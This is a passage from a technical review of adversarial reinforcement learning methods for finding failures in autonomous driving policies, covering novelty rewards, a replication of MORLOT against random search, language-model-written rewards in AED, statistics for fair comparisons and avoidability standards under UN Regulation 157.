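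The bonus shrinks as the new type becomes familiar. Once the bonus has nearly disappeared for both types, the first earns 6 points and the second 4.5, so the adversary can earn more by returning to the first. A novelty reward can therefore produce variety during training but still leave a final adversary that repeats one failure, so the tester has to save the failures found along the way.

As with Corso and colleagues' reward for dissimilar paths, someone has to define what makes a failure new. Qiu and colleagues object that VDARS still depends on manual design and assumptions about the particular driving task.

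When Qiu and colleagues used VDARS as a baseline, it typically found one or two of their three failure types, which is the only indication of how much variety the method achieves. But their results may not reflect the novelty reward at all. On the highway, their rates for the separate types add up, to two decimal places, to the 2021 success rates for value iteration, robust value iteration and D3QN, with both two and three adversaries. This agreement almost certainly means that the figures come from the same experiments. It also means that Qiu and colleagues counted every successful attack in those experiments as the tested car's fault.

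## Comparing reinforcement learning with random search

Training an adversary can take thousands of episodes, and a tester could use the same simulator time to run tests with road users that act at random. Learning is worthwhile only if it finds more failures, or more useful ones, than random search does in the same time.

*Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) reported a clear advantage for reinforcement learning over random search. A second team later repeated the experiment and found no such advantage.

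### One table for each requirement

MORLOT, a method by Ul Haq and colleagues, was used to test TransFuser in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. TransFuser is a neural network that plans a path from camera and laser-scanner data. It had to meet six requirements: stay in its lane, avoid hitting vehicles, avoid hitting pedestrians, avoid hitting fixed objects such as traffic signs, reach its destination in time, and obey traffic lights. MORLOT searches for violations of as many of these requirements as possible within one shared time budget. Giving each requirement its own share of the time would waste any share spent on a requirement that TransFuser never violates.

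MORLOT learns by Q-learning, which keeps a table with a row for every state and a column for every action. Each entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After every step, the learner updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Bigl[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Bigr].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.01, so each experience moves an entry 1% of the way towards the new estimate. The learner usually takes the action with the highest entry but sometimes takes a random one.

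MORLOT keeps six tables, one per requirement. For five requirements, the reward is 1,000,000 for a violation and otherwise $1/d$, where $d$ measures how far TransFuser is from a violation. The traffic-light reward is zero until a violation occurs. At each step, MORLOT uses the table of the unviolated requirement that had the highest reward one step earlier to choose its action. Once it causes a violation, it saves the sequence of actions and moves on to the remaining requirements. This part of the method comes from many-objective search, which pursues several goals at once and keeps the best example for each.

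MORLOT chooses among 17 small actions that change the throttle or steering of a vehicle in front, the movement of a pedestrian, or the rain, fog and light.

Ul Haq and colleagues ran each method ten times on each of three roads (a straight road, a left turn and a right turn), with four hours per run. MORLOT violated significantly more requirements than random search on every road, with p-values of 0.001 or less. A randomly chosen MORLOT run had a 91% to 99% chance of violating more requirements than a randomly chosen random-search run, counting ties as half. The gap was widest for collisions with other vehicles, which MORLOT caused in 22 of 30 runs and random search in none. Two evolutionary algorithms, which fix the whole sequence of actions before the simulation starts, did no better than random search.

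### Collisions that the program did not count

Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the experiment with the published code and 20 runs per method and road. They found an initially undocumented setting in the code that changed how the program detected violations in random search. By default, the setting was on and the program relied only on calculated distances, but turning it off made the program use the simulator's collision and lane sensors.

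In most logged collisions, the calculated distance came close to zero without reaching it. A random search that relied on this distance therefore caused collisions that the program did not count. MORLOT did not have this problem because its code set the distance to the violation threshold whenever a sensor reported a collision.

Giamattei and colleagues ran random search both ways. The table gives the average number of violations per run, with collisions between TransFuser and the vehicle in front in brackets.

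| Road | MORLOT | Random search with sensors | Random search with distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 (1.40) | 6.20 (1.50) | 1.70 (0) |
| Left turn | 16.35 (9.60) | 15.35 (9.20) | 5.50 (0) |
| Right turn | 5.45 (0.60) | 5.30 (0.45) | 1.10 (0) |

A Friedman test checked whether the share of requirements violated differed for at least one method, and a Dunn test then compared each pair. MORLOT and random search with sensors did not differ significantly on any road (p = 1.00, 0.86 and 1.00), and MORLOT was no faster. Both violated a larger share of requirements than random search with distances only (p < 0.0001).

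A non-significant test does not prove that two methods are equal, but their average totals differ by less than 7%. The version with distances only also reproduced the original result for random search, including the absence of vehicle collisions. The advantage that Ul Haq and colleagues reported therefore almost certainly came from how the program counted collisions.

### Why the tables taught MORLOT so little

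Q-learning can use what it has learned about a state only when that state comes up again. Giamattei and colleagues found that the number of rows in the Q-table grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, so MORLOT rarely met the same state twice. The code identified each state by a string of 19 unrounded values, although Ul Haq and colleagues describe a ten-by-ten grid for positions and rounded speeds. Gaps of 9.13 and 9.14 metres therefore had separate rows, and nothing learned in one helped in the other. Each visit also changes only one of the 17 entries in a row.

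Dividing the values into wide bins would make states recur, but it would lose information. With ten-metre bins, gaps of 1 metre and 9 metres share a row of the table, although they may require different actions. The table would also still be large, since five bins for each of 19 values give about $1.9\times10^{13}$ states.

Three of the rewards also guided the search poorly. The traffic-light reward was almost always zero, so it gave no guidance. The reward for making TransFuser miss its destination started at its maximum and fell as the car advanced, largely regardless of what MORLOT did. The reward for collisions with fixed objects misdirected the search. Its average of 6.8 was the third highest, yet no run produced such a collision. Once MORLOT had violated the easier requirements, it kept choosing the table for fixed objects until its budget ran out.

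The discount factor of 0.9 was also low for episodes of up to 2,500 steps. After discounting, a collision 86 steps away is worth $1{,}000{,}000\times0.9^{86}\approx116$ points. The average distance reward for the vehicle in front, 12.1 points per step, is worth $12.1/(1-0.9)=121$ points if collected indefinitely. A perfect learner would therefore have had little reason to give up a position close to TransFuser for a collision that took more than 86 steps to set up.

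### A neural network in place of the table

Giamattei and colleagues then kept only the requirement to avoid the vehicle in front and replaced the table with a Deep Q-Network (DQN), which can apply what it learned in one state to similar states. They ran DQN, Q-learning and random search 20 times each on every road, again for four hours.

| Road | DQN's collisions compared with random search | p-value |
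|---|---|---|
| Straight | about twice as many | 0.004 |
| Left turn | fewer | 0.002 |
| Right turn | about twice as many | 0.003 |

Q-learning with the same single reward still did no better than random search on any road (p = 1.00). Removing the competing rewards was therefore not enough to beat random search, and the improvement came from the neural network. On the straight road, DQN caused its first collision about an hour earlier on average, but a measure of collisions over the whole four hours did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

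On the left turn, DQN learned to bring the vehicle in front closer to TransFuser without a collision. It received the distance reward at every step and the collision reward almost never, so this is another case of a shaping reward that leads training away from failures. Random search did well on this turn partly by luck. Only four of the 17 actions affect the vehicle in front, and random steering to the left and right mostly cancels out. The vehicle therefore drove nearly straight, hit an obstacle directly ahead at the start of the curve, and stopped with its tail in TransFuser's lane.

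DQN's collisions on the other two roads were similar. It steered the vehicle in front into an obstacle beside the road, and TransFuser hit the part that stuck out. Giamattei and colleagues counted collisions and plotted the vehicle's paths but did not measure diversity, and many of the extra collisions may be the same type of failure. They also did not check whether TransFuser had enough time to stop.

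### Central control and independent cars

Another objection to MORLOT, from Doreste and colleagues, is that a single program controls the vehicle in front, the pedestrian and the weather, whereas real road users act independently. They argue that this central control can produce unrealistic or even invalid behaviour, and they make the same objection to the 2021 crash-rate method of Feng and colleagues.

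Their own adversary is a single car with its own observations. It starts training as a copy of the tested policy, so it can already drive. Its reward combines terms for speed, lane position, and closing in on the tested car with a bonus for a collision.

The experiment does not test the objection to central control, because it has only one adversarial car and central control involves several. Central control can be realistic if the tester limits what each road user may do, as Feng and colleagues did.

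The study is, however, a thorough comparison with random behaviour. Doreste and colleagues trained ten adversaries and tested each in ten runs of 2,000 episodes. Every adversary beat the random car significantly. They did not measure diversity and describe only two collision patterns: both cars changing lane at the same time, and the adversary moving into the tested car's lane.

*Dynasto* tested the same kind of adversary on two driving policies from that study, but defined failure more strictly. A collision counted only if the adversary had left a safe distance when it braked or cut in and had not accelerated into the tested car from behind. Near-duplicates did not count. The cars also started much further apart, at roughly 32 to 80 metres.

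Every method had 4,000 test executions and at least ten repetitions. A genetic algorithm, which improves fixed sequences of actions by recombining and altering the best ones, found more valid failures than the adversary of Doreste and colleagues, even though a fixed sequence cannot react to the tested car. In this test, reinforcement learning outperformed the genetic algorithm only when the adversary was rewarded solely for valid failures, the kind being counted.

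To measure diversity, *Dynasto* turns each failure into a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking. The distance between two failures is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. Grouping similar sequences reduced about 200 failures per policy to about 12 types.

### Failures per simulation and failures per hour

Chang and colleagues (2026) compare an adversary with cross-entropy search, which samples around its best attempts. They did not include random search, which is a weaker baseline. The adversary drives ahead of several other cars and succeeds if two of them come closer together than a set safety distance while it keeps its own safety distance.

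On the multi-lane road, the adversary found more failures per simulation, but cross-entropy search found more per hour because the adversary's simulations took more than three times as long.

| | Single lane: cross-entropy | Single lane: adversary | Multi-lane: cross-entropy | Multi-lane: adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per simulation | 3.6 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| Failures per hour | 528 | 51 | 193 | 77 |
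| Discrepancy | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.147 |
| Dispersion | 0.954 | 0.903 | 0.852 | 0.830 |
| Risk | 0.174 | 0.113 | 0.233 | 0.402 |
| Difference from ordinary driving | 1.067 | 0.883 | 0.087 | 0.009 |

Discrepancy and dispersion measure diversity, and lower values are better for both. Discrepancy is high when failures cluster in part of the possible range, and dispersion is high when they leave a large gap. The last two rows measure quality. Risk combines how close the cars came, how hard they braked and how fast they were going. The final row compares the adversary's driving with that of a car that is not trying to cause a failure.

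Chang and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that the adversary's failures are more realistic. They averaged only four runs, and the standard deviations in the last row (0.15 to 0.77) are larger than the differences between the methods on both roads. The higher risk on the multi-lane road is a clearer advantage, since the standard deviations there are only 0.015 and 0.064.

### A grid of behaviours

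Another approach, quality-diversity search, looks for the best example of each kind of behaviour instead of the best overall. In its best-known form, MAP-Elites, the tester chooses two or more features of behaviour, such as the speed at impact and the sideways movement just before it, and divides their ranges into a grid.

The search then repeatedly picks a test from the grid, changes it slightly, runs the tested policy on the new version, and finds the cell that matches the resulting behaviour. It adds the new test if the cell is empty, and otherwise keeps the better of the two tests.

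Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to policy testing. A test $x$ is a starting situation, and the search wants the tested policy to do badly, so each cell $b$ keeps

$$x_b^*=\arg\min_{x:\,b(x)=b}R(x),$$

where $b(x)$ is the cell for the policy's behaviour and $R(x)$ is the total reward that the policy earns. After the search, the tester goes through the grid and picks out the tests that ended in failure.

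In the toy example with three failure types, an adversary lost reward whenever it tried a less reliable type. The grid removes that loss, because a rare failure that fills an empty cell stays there no matter how many common failures the search finds in other cells.

Mazouni and colleagues compared MAP-Elites and novelty search with random testing. Novelty search ignores quality and looks only for new behaviour. The policies they tested landed a simulated spacecraft, walked on two legs or drove a taxi around a grid, so none drove on a realistic road. Each method had 5,000 tests and ten repetitions. The table gives the changes relative to random testing.

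| Task | Failures: MAP-Elites | Failures: novelty search | Cells containing a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | up to +206% | up to +152% | +189% and +138% |
| Walker | +30% | +56% | no significant difference |
| Taxi | up to +12% | −23% | no significant difference |

In the spacecraft task, MAP-Elites found roughly three times as many failures as random search, in roughly three times as many cells, so its failures were about as varied as those from random search. In the walking task, it found more failures without covering more cells.

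The results differed on a second measure, the average distance from each failure's final state to its three nearest neighbours. The spacecraft failures found by quality-diversity search had final states up to 30% closer together than those found by random search. The grid recorded where and how fast the spacecraft first touched the ground. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that it touched down in many places but then hit the same edge of the landscape. The grid counts these failures as many types, but a developer might consider them all the same type.

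The choice of features also affected how many failures the search found. Across four grids for the walker, novelty search found from about 20% fewer to 90% more failures than random testing. MAP-Elites always found at least 11.5% more than random testing. A later article, *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, reports that the method also works when repeated runs of the same test can end differently, and with a general-purpose grid that needs no knowledge of the task.

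Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, later tested quality-diversity search on a driving policy in CARLA, along with MDPFuzz, which repeatedly alters starting situations, and three other methods. None of these trains an adversary, but the study includes a random baseline and gives every method 12 hours, with five repetitions. They counted a crash only if a second driving policy completed the same test, which excludes most tests that no policy could pass. The table shows three of the methods.

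| Method | Crashes | Standard deviation | Groups of similar crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 157 | 4.5% | 6.2 |
| Quality-diversity search | 195 | 68% | 4.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 291 | 55% | 2.0 |

Quality-diversity search found more crashes than random testing but fewer groups of crashes. Its lead of 38 crashes is uncertain because the standard deviation over five runs was 68%, which gives a standard error of about 60 crashes.

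### What a fair comparison needs

Each method should have the same simulation budget, including any training. Suppose an adversary trains for $N$ episodes and then succeeds at rate $p_a$, while random behaviour succeeds at rate $p_r$ from the start. If failures during training don't count, the adversary catches up after

$$n=\frac{N\,p_a}{p_a-p_r}$$

episodes in total. With the 2,000 training episodes of Doreste and colleagues and their success rates of 95% for the adversary and 39% for the random car, this is about 3,400 episodes. If random behaviour almost never succeeded, the adversary would catch up soon after training ended, provided that it had found failures to learn from. Learning therefore has the most to gain against policies that rarely fail, which are also the hardest to train against. Where methods differ in speed, as in the study by Chang and colleagues, a comparison should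 give results per hour as well as per simulation.

The same program should detect failures for every method, using the same definition of failure. The MORLOT comparison broke this rule by accident. The definition should also exclude collisions that the tested car could not have avoided.

Both training and random search vary from run to run, so a comparison needs enough repetitions with different random seeds. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between two methods that each have standard deviation $\sigma$, a common rule of thumb is

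$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per method. If $\sigma$ is 60% of the average, detecting a 50% difference takes about 23 runs per method. Five runs can reliably detect only a difference of about 107%, or slightly more than a doubling.

The number of distinct failures matters more than the number of crashes. Kang and colleagues treat two crashes as different if their starting situations or paths differ, which makes nearly every crash unique. By that count, MDPFuzz found 85% more crashes than random testing, but only a third as many groups of crashes. *DreamTest* (2026), which predicts failures with a learned model of the simulator, offers an explanation for such results. A search with accurate guidance can stay near one failure, where small changes keep reproducing the same crash. Rewarding variety directly can help. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella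 (2025) found up to 83% more unique failures of a self-driving agent when their search aimed for both likely failures and varied ones.

A comparison should also include simplified versions of the method. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) removed the part of MDPFuzz that steers it towards unfamiliar situations, and the simpler version found more failures in most cases. The equivalent test for a learned adversary would replace the trained policy with random choices and keep the road users, actions and starting positions the same.

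## Rewards written by a language model for each accident type

Corso and colleagues' reward for dissimilar paths and the novelty reward in VDARS, the 2024 successor to STARS, encourage a single adversary to vary its behaviour. In AED, Qiu and colleagues instead train a separate adversary for each accident type, using a reward that a language model writes for that type.

Qiu and colleagues see two problems with hand-written rewards. First, the designer has to separate the tested car's mistakes from the adversary's, which takes expert judgement and may not carry over to another kind of road. Second, training with a single reward tends to lead to the most probable failure. They don't expect general measures of variety to solve the second problem, because two failures can differ on such a measure in a way that means nothing to an accident investigator. An investigator would recognise a category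 such as "collision during a left lane change".

### Language models as reward writers

AED builds on two methods from robotics. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave a language model the code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, and asked it to write the reward as a short program. The model wrote 16 candidates, a training run tested each one, and the model revised the best. After five rounds, its rewards outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 robot tasks.

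Eureka needs a fitness score, an automatic measure of how well a trained agent has done the task. The collision rate, the obvious score for an adversary, would favour whichever reward best teaches ramming. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) describes the same problem in a nail-hammering task, where choosing rewards by task completion alone can favour a robot that strikes the nail with the hammer's handle. A fitness score for adversaries would have to count only failures that are the driving policy's fault, and the hard part is finding a rule for deciding fault.

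*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the score with a person's choices. In each round, the language model writes six rewards, and the person watches videos of the agents trained on them and picks the best and the worst. The model then receives those two rewards and data from their training, and writes six more. Five rounds take 49 comparisons. With simulated choices, *ICPL* did about as well as Eureka. Older methods that learn a reward from comparisons alone did worse on most of the harder tasks, even with 15,000 comparisons.

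Yu and colleagues also asked for a humanoid robot that jumps like a person, which has no obvious score. Many candidates lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, and would have passed a test based on height above the ground. In the first round, a volunteer rejected these and chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground. Later rounds produced a two-legged jump, and 17 of 20 other volunteers preferred the final result to the best jump obtained without feedback. People can often recognise fault in a collision, too, without being able to write a formula for it.

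### Six candidates for a left lane change

For each accident type, the language model in AED writes a description with examples, reasons for blaming the tested car and criteria for recognising the type. It then writes six reward programs, using this description and information about what the adversaries can observe and do. AED trains a separate set of adversaries with each program. A human evaluator compares the results, using videos and human-written criteria for a responsible failure, and keeps the best program.

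Qiu and colleagues work through one example, a highway collision during a left lane change, with three adversaries and D3QN as the tested policy. The program the evaluator chose checks whether the tested car was changing lanes to the left before the collision and whether the tested policy was to blame. It also limits the adversaries' steering angles and acceleration, much as STARS penalises aggressive driving.

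Even so, only 36.67% of the recorded trajectories were responsible left-lane-change accidents, while 1.00% were rear-end collisions and 62.33% were ineffective, meaning the tested policy was not at fault. (These percentages are consistent with 110, 3 and 187 of 300 trajectories.) *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) warns that language models can write rewards that look plausible but are wrong, and recommends human approval in safety-critical uses. Here a person had picked the best of six rewards, but most of the accidents were still not the intended type.

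### Learning which accidents were intended

AED's last step uses these mixed results as training data for a second reward, $\hat r$. The responsible left-lane-change accidents are positive examples. The ineffective accidents and those of other types, including accidents caused by the adversaries trained for those types, are negative examples. At each step, $\hat r$ gives a score that depends on an adversary's observation and action. Let $R^+$ be the sum of these scores over a positive trajectory and $R^-$ the sum over a negative one. The model's probability of preferring the positive trajectory is

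$$\hat P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R^+-R^-)}} .$$

Training minimises the sum of $-\log\hat P$ over all pairs. If both trajectories have the same total reward, $\hat P$ is 50% and the pair adds 0.69 to the loss. If the positive trajectory's total is 2 points higher, $\hat P$ is 88% and the pair adds 0.13. Training therefore raises the totals of positive trajectories relative to those of negative ones. The 300 trajectories alone would provide 110 × 190 = 20,900 pairs, without anyone having to compare trajectories pair by pair.

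The adversaries then train on the program and $\hat r$ together. Because $\hat r$ scores every step, it can also reward the positioning that tends to come before a left-lane-change accident, as a shaping reward would. In the example, the share of intended accidents rose to 88.89%.

The formula comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which people compared video clips one or two seconds long. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of the answers were random, which reduces the benefit of extreme differences in total reward. Qiu and colleagues do not describe this precaution. In AED, the positive trajectory is always the preferred one, so once $\hat r$ separates the two groups, multiplying it by a larger number lowers the loss further. The size of $\hat r$ then depends on when training stops, and Qiu and colleagues do not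 say how they weight it against the program.

Christiano and colleagues also kept collecting comparisons while the agent trained, which prevented the agent from exploiting errors in the learned reward. AED learns $\hat r$ from trajectories recorded beforehand, so an adversary could find new behaviour that $\hat r$ overvalues. The rise to 88.89% suggests that this was not a serious problem here, since that figure is based on accident type and fault rather than $\hat r$ score.

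Qiu and colleagues compared AED with Parallel Eureka, a version without the preference step, for three accident types in each of 12 settings. The preference step raised the rate in 29 of the 36 comparisons, left it unchanged in three and lowered it in four. The median gain was about 3 percentage points. The step helped most in the left-lane-change example, for which this comparison gives a starting rate of 32.22% rather than 36.67%. The paper does not explain the difference.

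Nearly all of these rates are multiples of 1/180, which suggests that each was measured over 180 test episodes. At that sample size, a rate near 10% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so many of the individual gains could be chance. A consistent improvement in 29 cases is harder to explain by chance, although some of it may come from additional training. Ni and colleagues also found a benefit from combining the two kinds of reward. In their hammer task, the robot succeeded 54% of the time with the written reward, 49% with the learned one and 98% with both.

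### The comparison with VDARS

The main experiment used the highway and roundabout from the STARS tests and three of the same policies: value iteration (VI), robust value iteration (RVI) and D3QN. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a responsible failure of each type, with VDARS before the slash and AED after it. The number in each column heading is the number of adversaries.

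| Road and failure type | VI, 2 | RVI, 2 | D3QN, 2 | VI, 3 | RVI, 3 | D3QN, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, left lane change | 34.2 / 100 | 61.9 / 100 | 25.8 / 90.0 | 44.4 / 100 | 79.5 / 100 | 58.2 / 88.9 |
| Highway, right lane change | 39.6 / 95.0 | 11.2 / 87.8 | 0 / 100 | 26.9 / 90.0 | 5.1 / 90.6 | 0 / 12.2 |
| Highway, rear-end | 2.3 / 60.6 | 1.5 / 63.9 | 1.9 / 31.1 | 1.5 / 95.6 | 0.9 / 82.2 | 0 / 55.0 |
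| Roundabout, left lane change | 2.6 / 6.7 | 1.7 / 8.3 | 0.6 / 8.9 | 1.5 / 3.3 | 2.7 / 4.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Roundabout, right lane change | 11.1 / 10.6 | 12.2 / 10.6 | 1.5 / 3.9 | 13.3 / 24.4 | 17.0 / 16.1 | 0 / 8.3 |
| Roundabout, rear-end | 6.1 / 6.7 | 13.9 / 3.3 | 5.3 / 21.7 | 10.7 / 17.8 | 7.3 / 11.7 | 0 / 5.0 |

AED has the higher rate in 31 of the 36 comparisons. It ties once and does worse in four, all at the roundabout. Three of those four gaps are smaller than 2 points and could easily be due to chance. The fourth is for rear-end collisions with robust value iteration and two adversaries, where AED reached 3.33% and VDARS 13.90%.

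These comparisons overstate AED's advantage because the two sets of figures measure different things. The VDARS rates match the total success rates that Liu and colleagues reported for STARS in 2021, both on the highway and, within rounding, in five of the six roundabout settings. Each VDARS column therefore appears to sort one general adversary's failures by type, so its rates cannot add up to more than 100%. AED's figures come from three specialists, each tested on its own episodes and rewarded for the type being counted, so their rates can add up to as much as 300%.

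In the remaining setting, the roundabout with D3QN and three adversaries, VDARS has a rate of zero for every accident type, but Liu and colleagues reported a total of 20.75%. Qiu and colleagues do not mention this discrepancy. If those failures belong in the comparison, AED's 8.33% and 5.00% may not be improvements.

### Three specialists against one general adversary

A tester with a fixed number of test episodes could give them all to the general adversary or divide them equally among the three specialists. The next table compares these choices, using the 2021 totals for the general adversary. The last column is the average of the specialists' rates, which is the rate the tester would get by dividing the episodes equally. This average slightly understates AED's yield if the specialists also cause responsible failures of types they were not trained for.

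| Road, tested policy, adversaries | General adversary, all types | Best AED specialist | Average of three specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, VI, 2 | 76.1% | 100% | 85.2% |
| Highway, RVI, 2 | 74.6% | 100% | 83.9% |
| Highway, D3QN, 2 | 27.8% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Highway, VI, 3 | 72.8% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Highway, RVI, 3 | 85.5% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Highway, D3QN, 3 | 58.2% | 88.9% | 52.0% |
| Roundabout, VI, 2 | 19.8% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
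| Roundabout, RVI, 2 | 27.8% | 10.6% | 7.4% |
| Roundabout, D3QN, 2 | 7.3% | 21.7% | 11.5% |
| Roundabout, VI, 3 | 25.6% | 24.4% | 15.2% |
| Roundabout, RVI, 3 | 27.0% | 16.1% | 10.7% |
| Roundabout, D3QN, 3 | 20.8% | 8.3% | 4.4% |

On the highway, the specialists find more failures than the general adversary in five of the six settings. The difference is clearest with D3QN and two adversaries, where the left specialist succeeds in 90% of episodes, the right specialist in 100%, and the general adversary in 27.75%. At the roundabout, the general adversary finds more failures in five of the six settings. With value iteration and two adversaries, it succeeds in 19.78% of episodes, while no specialist exceeds 10.56%.

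On the highway, the specialists help most with accident types that the general adversary rarely causes. Against value iteration with two adversaries, 300 episodes with the general adversary would produce about 103 failures during left lane changes, 119 during right lane changes and 7 rear-end collisions. Running each specialist for 100 episodes would produce about 100, 95 and 61, which is fewer lane-change failures but almost nine times as many rear-end collisions. In every highway setting, the specialists would find at least five times as many rear-end collisions as the general adversary, even though only a third of their episodes target that type.

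Two other differences affect the comparison in opposite directions. One is that the VDARS rates include every successful attack, whoever was at fault. When AED's reward program first trained the left-lane-change adversaries, 62.33% of the recorded accidents failed the test of fault. The VDARS rates might have been lower under the same test.

AED, however, needs much more training. Each adversarial policy trains for 10 million steps. If all six candidates for each accident type train for that long and the preference step adds one more run per type, three types require $3\times(6+1)\times10=210$ million steps, compared with 10 million for one general adversary. A tester could get more use out of that training by reusing the rewards on other driving policies, provided the rewards still work there.

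### Counting the types

Qiu and colleagues also measure the variety of failures directly. They train each method three times and give it a score, which starts at 1 for the most common failure type in the first run. For each later run, they add the share of that run's responsible failures that belong to the most common type not yet counted. AED scores close to the maximum of 3 in every setting, while VDARS usually scores between 1 and 2.

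This rule favours adversaries that each cause a single accident type. Three such adversaries, each causing a different type, would score 3, while an adversary that causes all three types equally often in every run would score only $1+\tfrac13+\tfrac13\approx1.67$. AED also trains with a different reward in each of its three runs, while VDARS uses the same reward in every run. Against value iteration with two adversaries on the highway, VDARS caused all three types, but its score would be $1+0.45+0.03=1.48$ if every run had the same mix of failures.

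A simpler measure is whether a method caused each type at all. VDARS caused all three types in 9 of the 12 settings, and AED did so in 11. The general adversary often finds the rare types, but they make up so few of the failures it causes that a short test could miss them. Against D3QN with two adversaries on the highway, about 93% of the failures it caused were left lane changes and 7% were rear-end collisions. Liu and colleagues took their two examples of varied failures from this setting.

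AED therefore makes rare failure types much more common on the highway, and it finds a few that the general adversary missed. One is a collision while D3QN changes lanes to the right, which occurred in every episode with two adversaries. The roundabout results do not show the same benefit. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the language model from the effect of having one reward per type, because it includes no adversaries with a hand-written reward for each of the three types.

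### The list and the evaluator

AED targets exactly the three accident types that Qiu and colleagues count. They suggest that a language model can consider a broad range of types, but they did not test more than these three. AED also does not reward variety within a type, so the left-lane-change adversaries can cause the same accident in every episode and still earn the full reward.

Asking the language model for more rewards may not produce more failure types. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to train drivers for a racing game. The language model's rewards looked different, but they mostly combined the same components in different proportions. Once the researchers adjusted the components' weights, the rewards' correlation with one of the best rewards was close to 1 on average. In AED, the variety probably comes from the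 three separate descriptions rather than from the six candidate rewards for each.

AED also depends on a human evaluator to choose among those candidates, so it is not fully automatic. Qiu and colleagues did not test AED without the evaluator. In the racing study, all ten final drivers met the standards for collisions and staying on the track when a person gave feedback after each round, but only three of ten did when a language model gave the feedback.

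A model that watches the videos might replace some of this work. The vision-language model in the racing study agreed with human judges 74% of the time, nearly as often as the judges agreed with one another (79%). In Ni and colleagues' robot tasks, such a model picked the better of two videos 51.5% of the time, picked the worse one 15.0% of the time and otherwise gave no preference. Fault may be harder to judge from a video than racing or hammering. Yu and colleagues left out one of their tasks, in which a robot dog follows random commands, because viewers could not tell whether it was obeying them. Viewers would have similar trouble judging fault in a collision if the video did not show how much time the tested car had to react.

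Later work removes the list. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses one language model to write complete test scenarios, including the positions and speeds of the other cars, and a stronger model to redirect it when progress stalls. It measures variety by comparing these positions and speeds, and checks whether the tested car had enough room or stopping distance to avoid each collision.

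## Generating only collisions that could have been avoided

In AED, a person watches videos of collisions and judges whether the tested policy was to blame. Several methods from 2026 replace most of that judgement by calculating whether a better driver would have avoided the collision. SaFeR and ScenePilot use the result to steer the adversary, while CARS uses it to sort the collisions afterwards.

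### Sixteen metres to stop

A car that drives at 15 metres per second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs

$$\frac{15^2}{2\times7}\approx16.1\text{ metres}$$

to stop. If a stationary obstacle appears 10 metres ahead, braking cannot prevent the crash, even with no reaction time. Swerving probably won't help either. The car has 0.67 seconds before impact, and a sideways acceleration of 7 metres per second squared moves it only about 1.6 metres in that time, less than its own width. If the obstacle appears 20 metres ahead, the car can stop, but it has to start braking within about 0.26 seconds.

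Whether the tested car could have avoided a collision does not settle whether it was to blame. Suppose the obstacle is a car that has just swerved into the lane and stopped. The tested car could not have avoided it at 10 metres. It could have at 20 metres, though most people would blame the other driver. If the other car had instead been ahead all along and braked normally, and the tested car hit it because it was following only 8 metres behind, the tested car would be at fault. The original text of UN Regulation 157, which Lexploria reproduces, requires an automated car at this speed to stay about 23 metres behind the car ahead.

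Whether a collision could have been avoided also depends on how far back the policy's decisions are examined. A car that passes a row of parked vans at 15 metres per second cannot stop for something that appears 10 metres ahead. At 8 metres per second, it would need only 4.6 metres to brake to a stop, which leaves almost 0.7 seconds to react. A policy that chose the wrong speed earlier can therefore be at fault for a crash that was unavoidable in the last second.

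### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, the lane-keeping regulation that forbids preventable collisions, came into force in January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, the regulation provides two driver models for deciding which collisions are preventable in three types of motorway event. When a collision is not preventable, the car can only make it less severe.

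Xiao and colleagues use a version called the Fuzzy Safety Model and list the regulation's parameters for it:

- The driver starts to brake 0.75 seconds after detecting the danger.
- Comfortable braking is 4 metres per second squared, and the hardest braking is 6.
- Braking builds up at 12.65 metres per second cubed, so it takes about half a second to reach full strength.
- The other vehicle can brake at up to 7 metres per second squared.
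- The smallest gap at a standstill is 2 metres.

The model calculates two danger scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score $P$ measures whether the driver could still stop if the other vehicle braked hard, and the critical score $C$ measures whether a collision is imminent. The driver's braking is then

$$b=\begin{cases}4+2C & \text{if } C>0\\ 4P & \text{if } C=0.\end{cases}$$

At its hardest braking, this driver needs about 33.5 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, roughly twice the physical minimum in the earlier example.

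| Obstacle appears at | Instant braking at 7 m/s² | Driver in the regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | hits at 9.2 m/s | hits at 15 m/s |
| 20 m | stops | hits at 12.7 m/s |
| 40 m | stops | stops |

The crash at 20 metres is therefore physically avoidable but counts as unavoidable under the regulation's standard. A developer who uses that standard would excuse an automated car for a crash that its faster reactions should have prevented.

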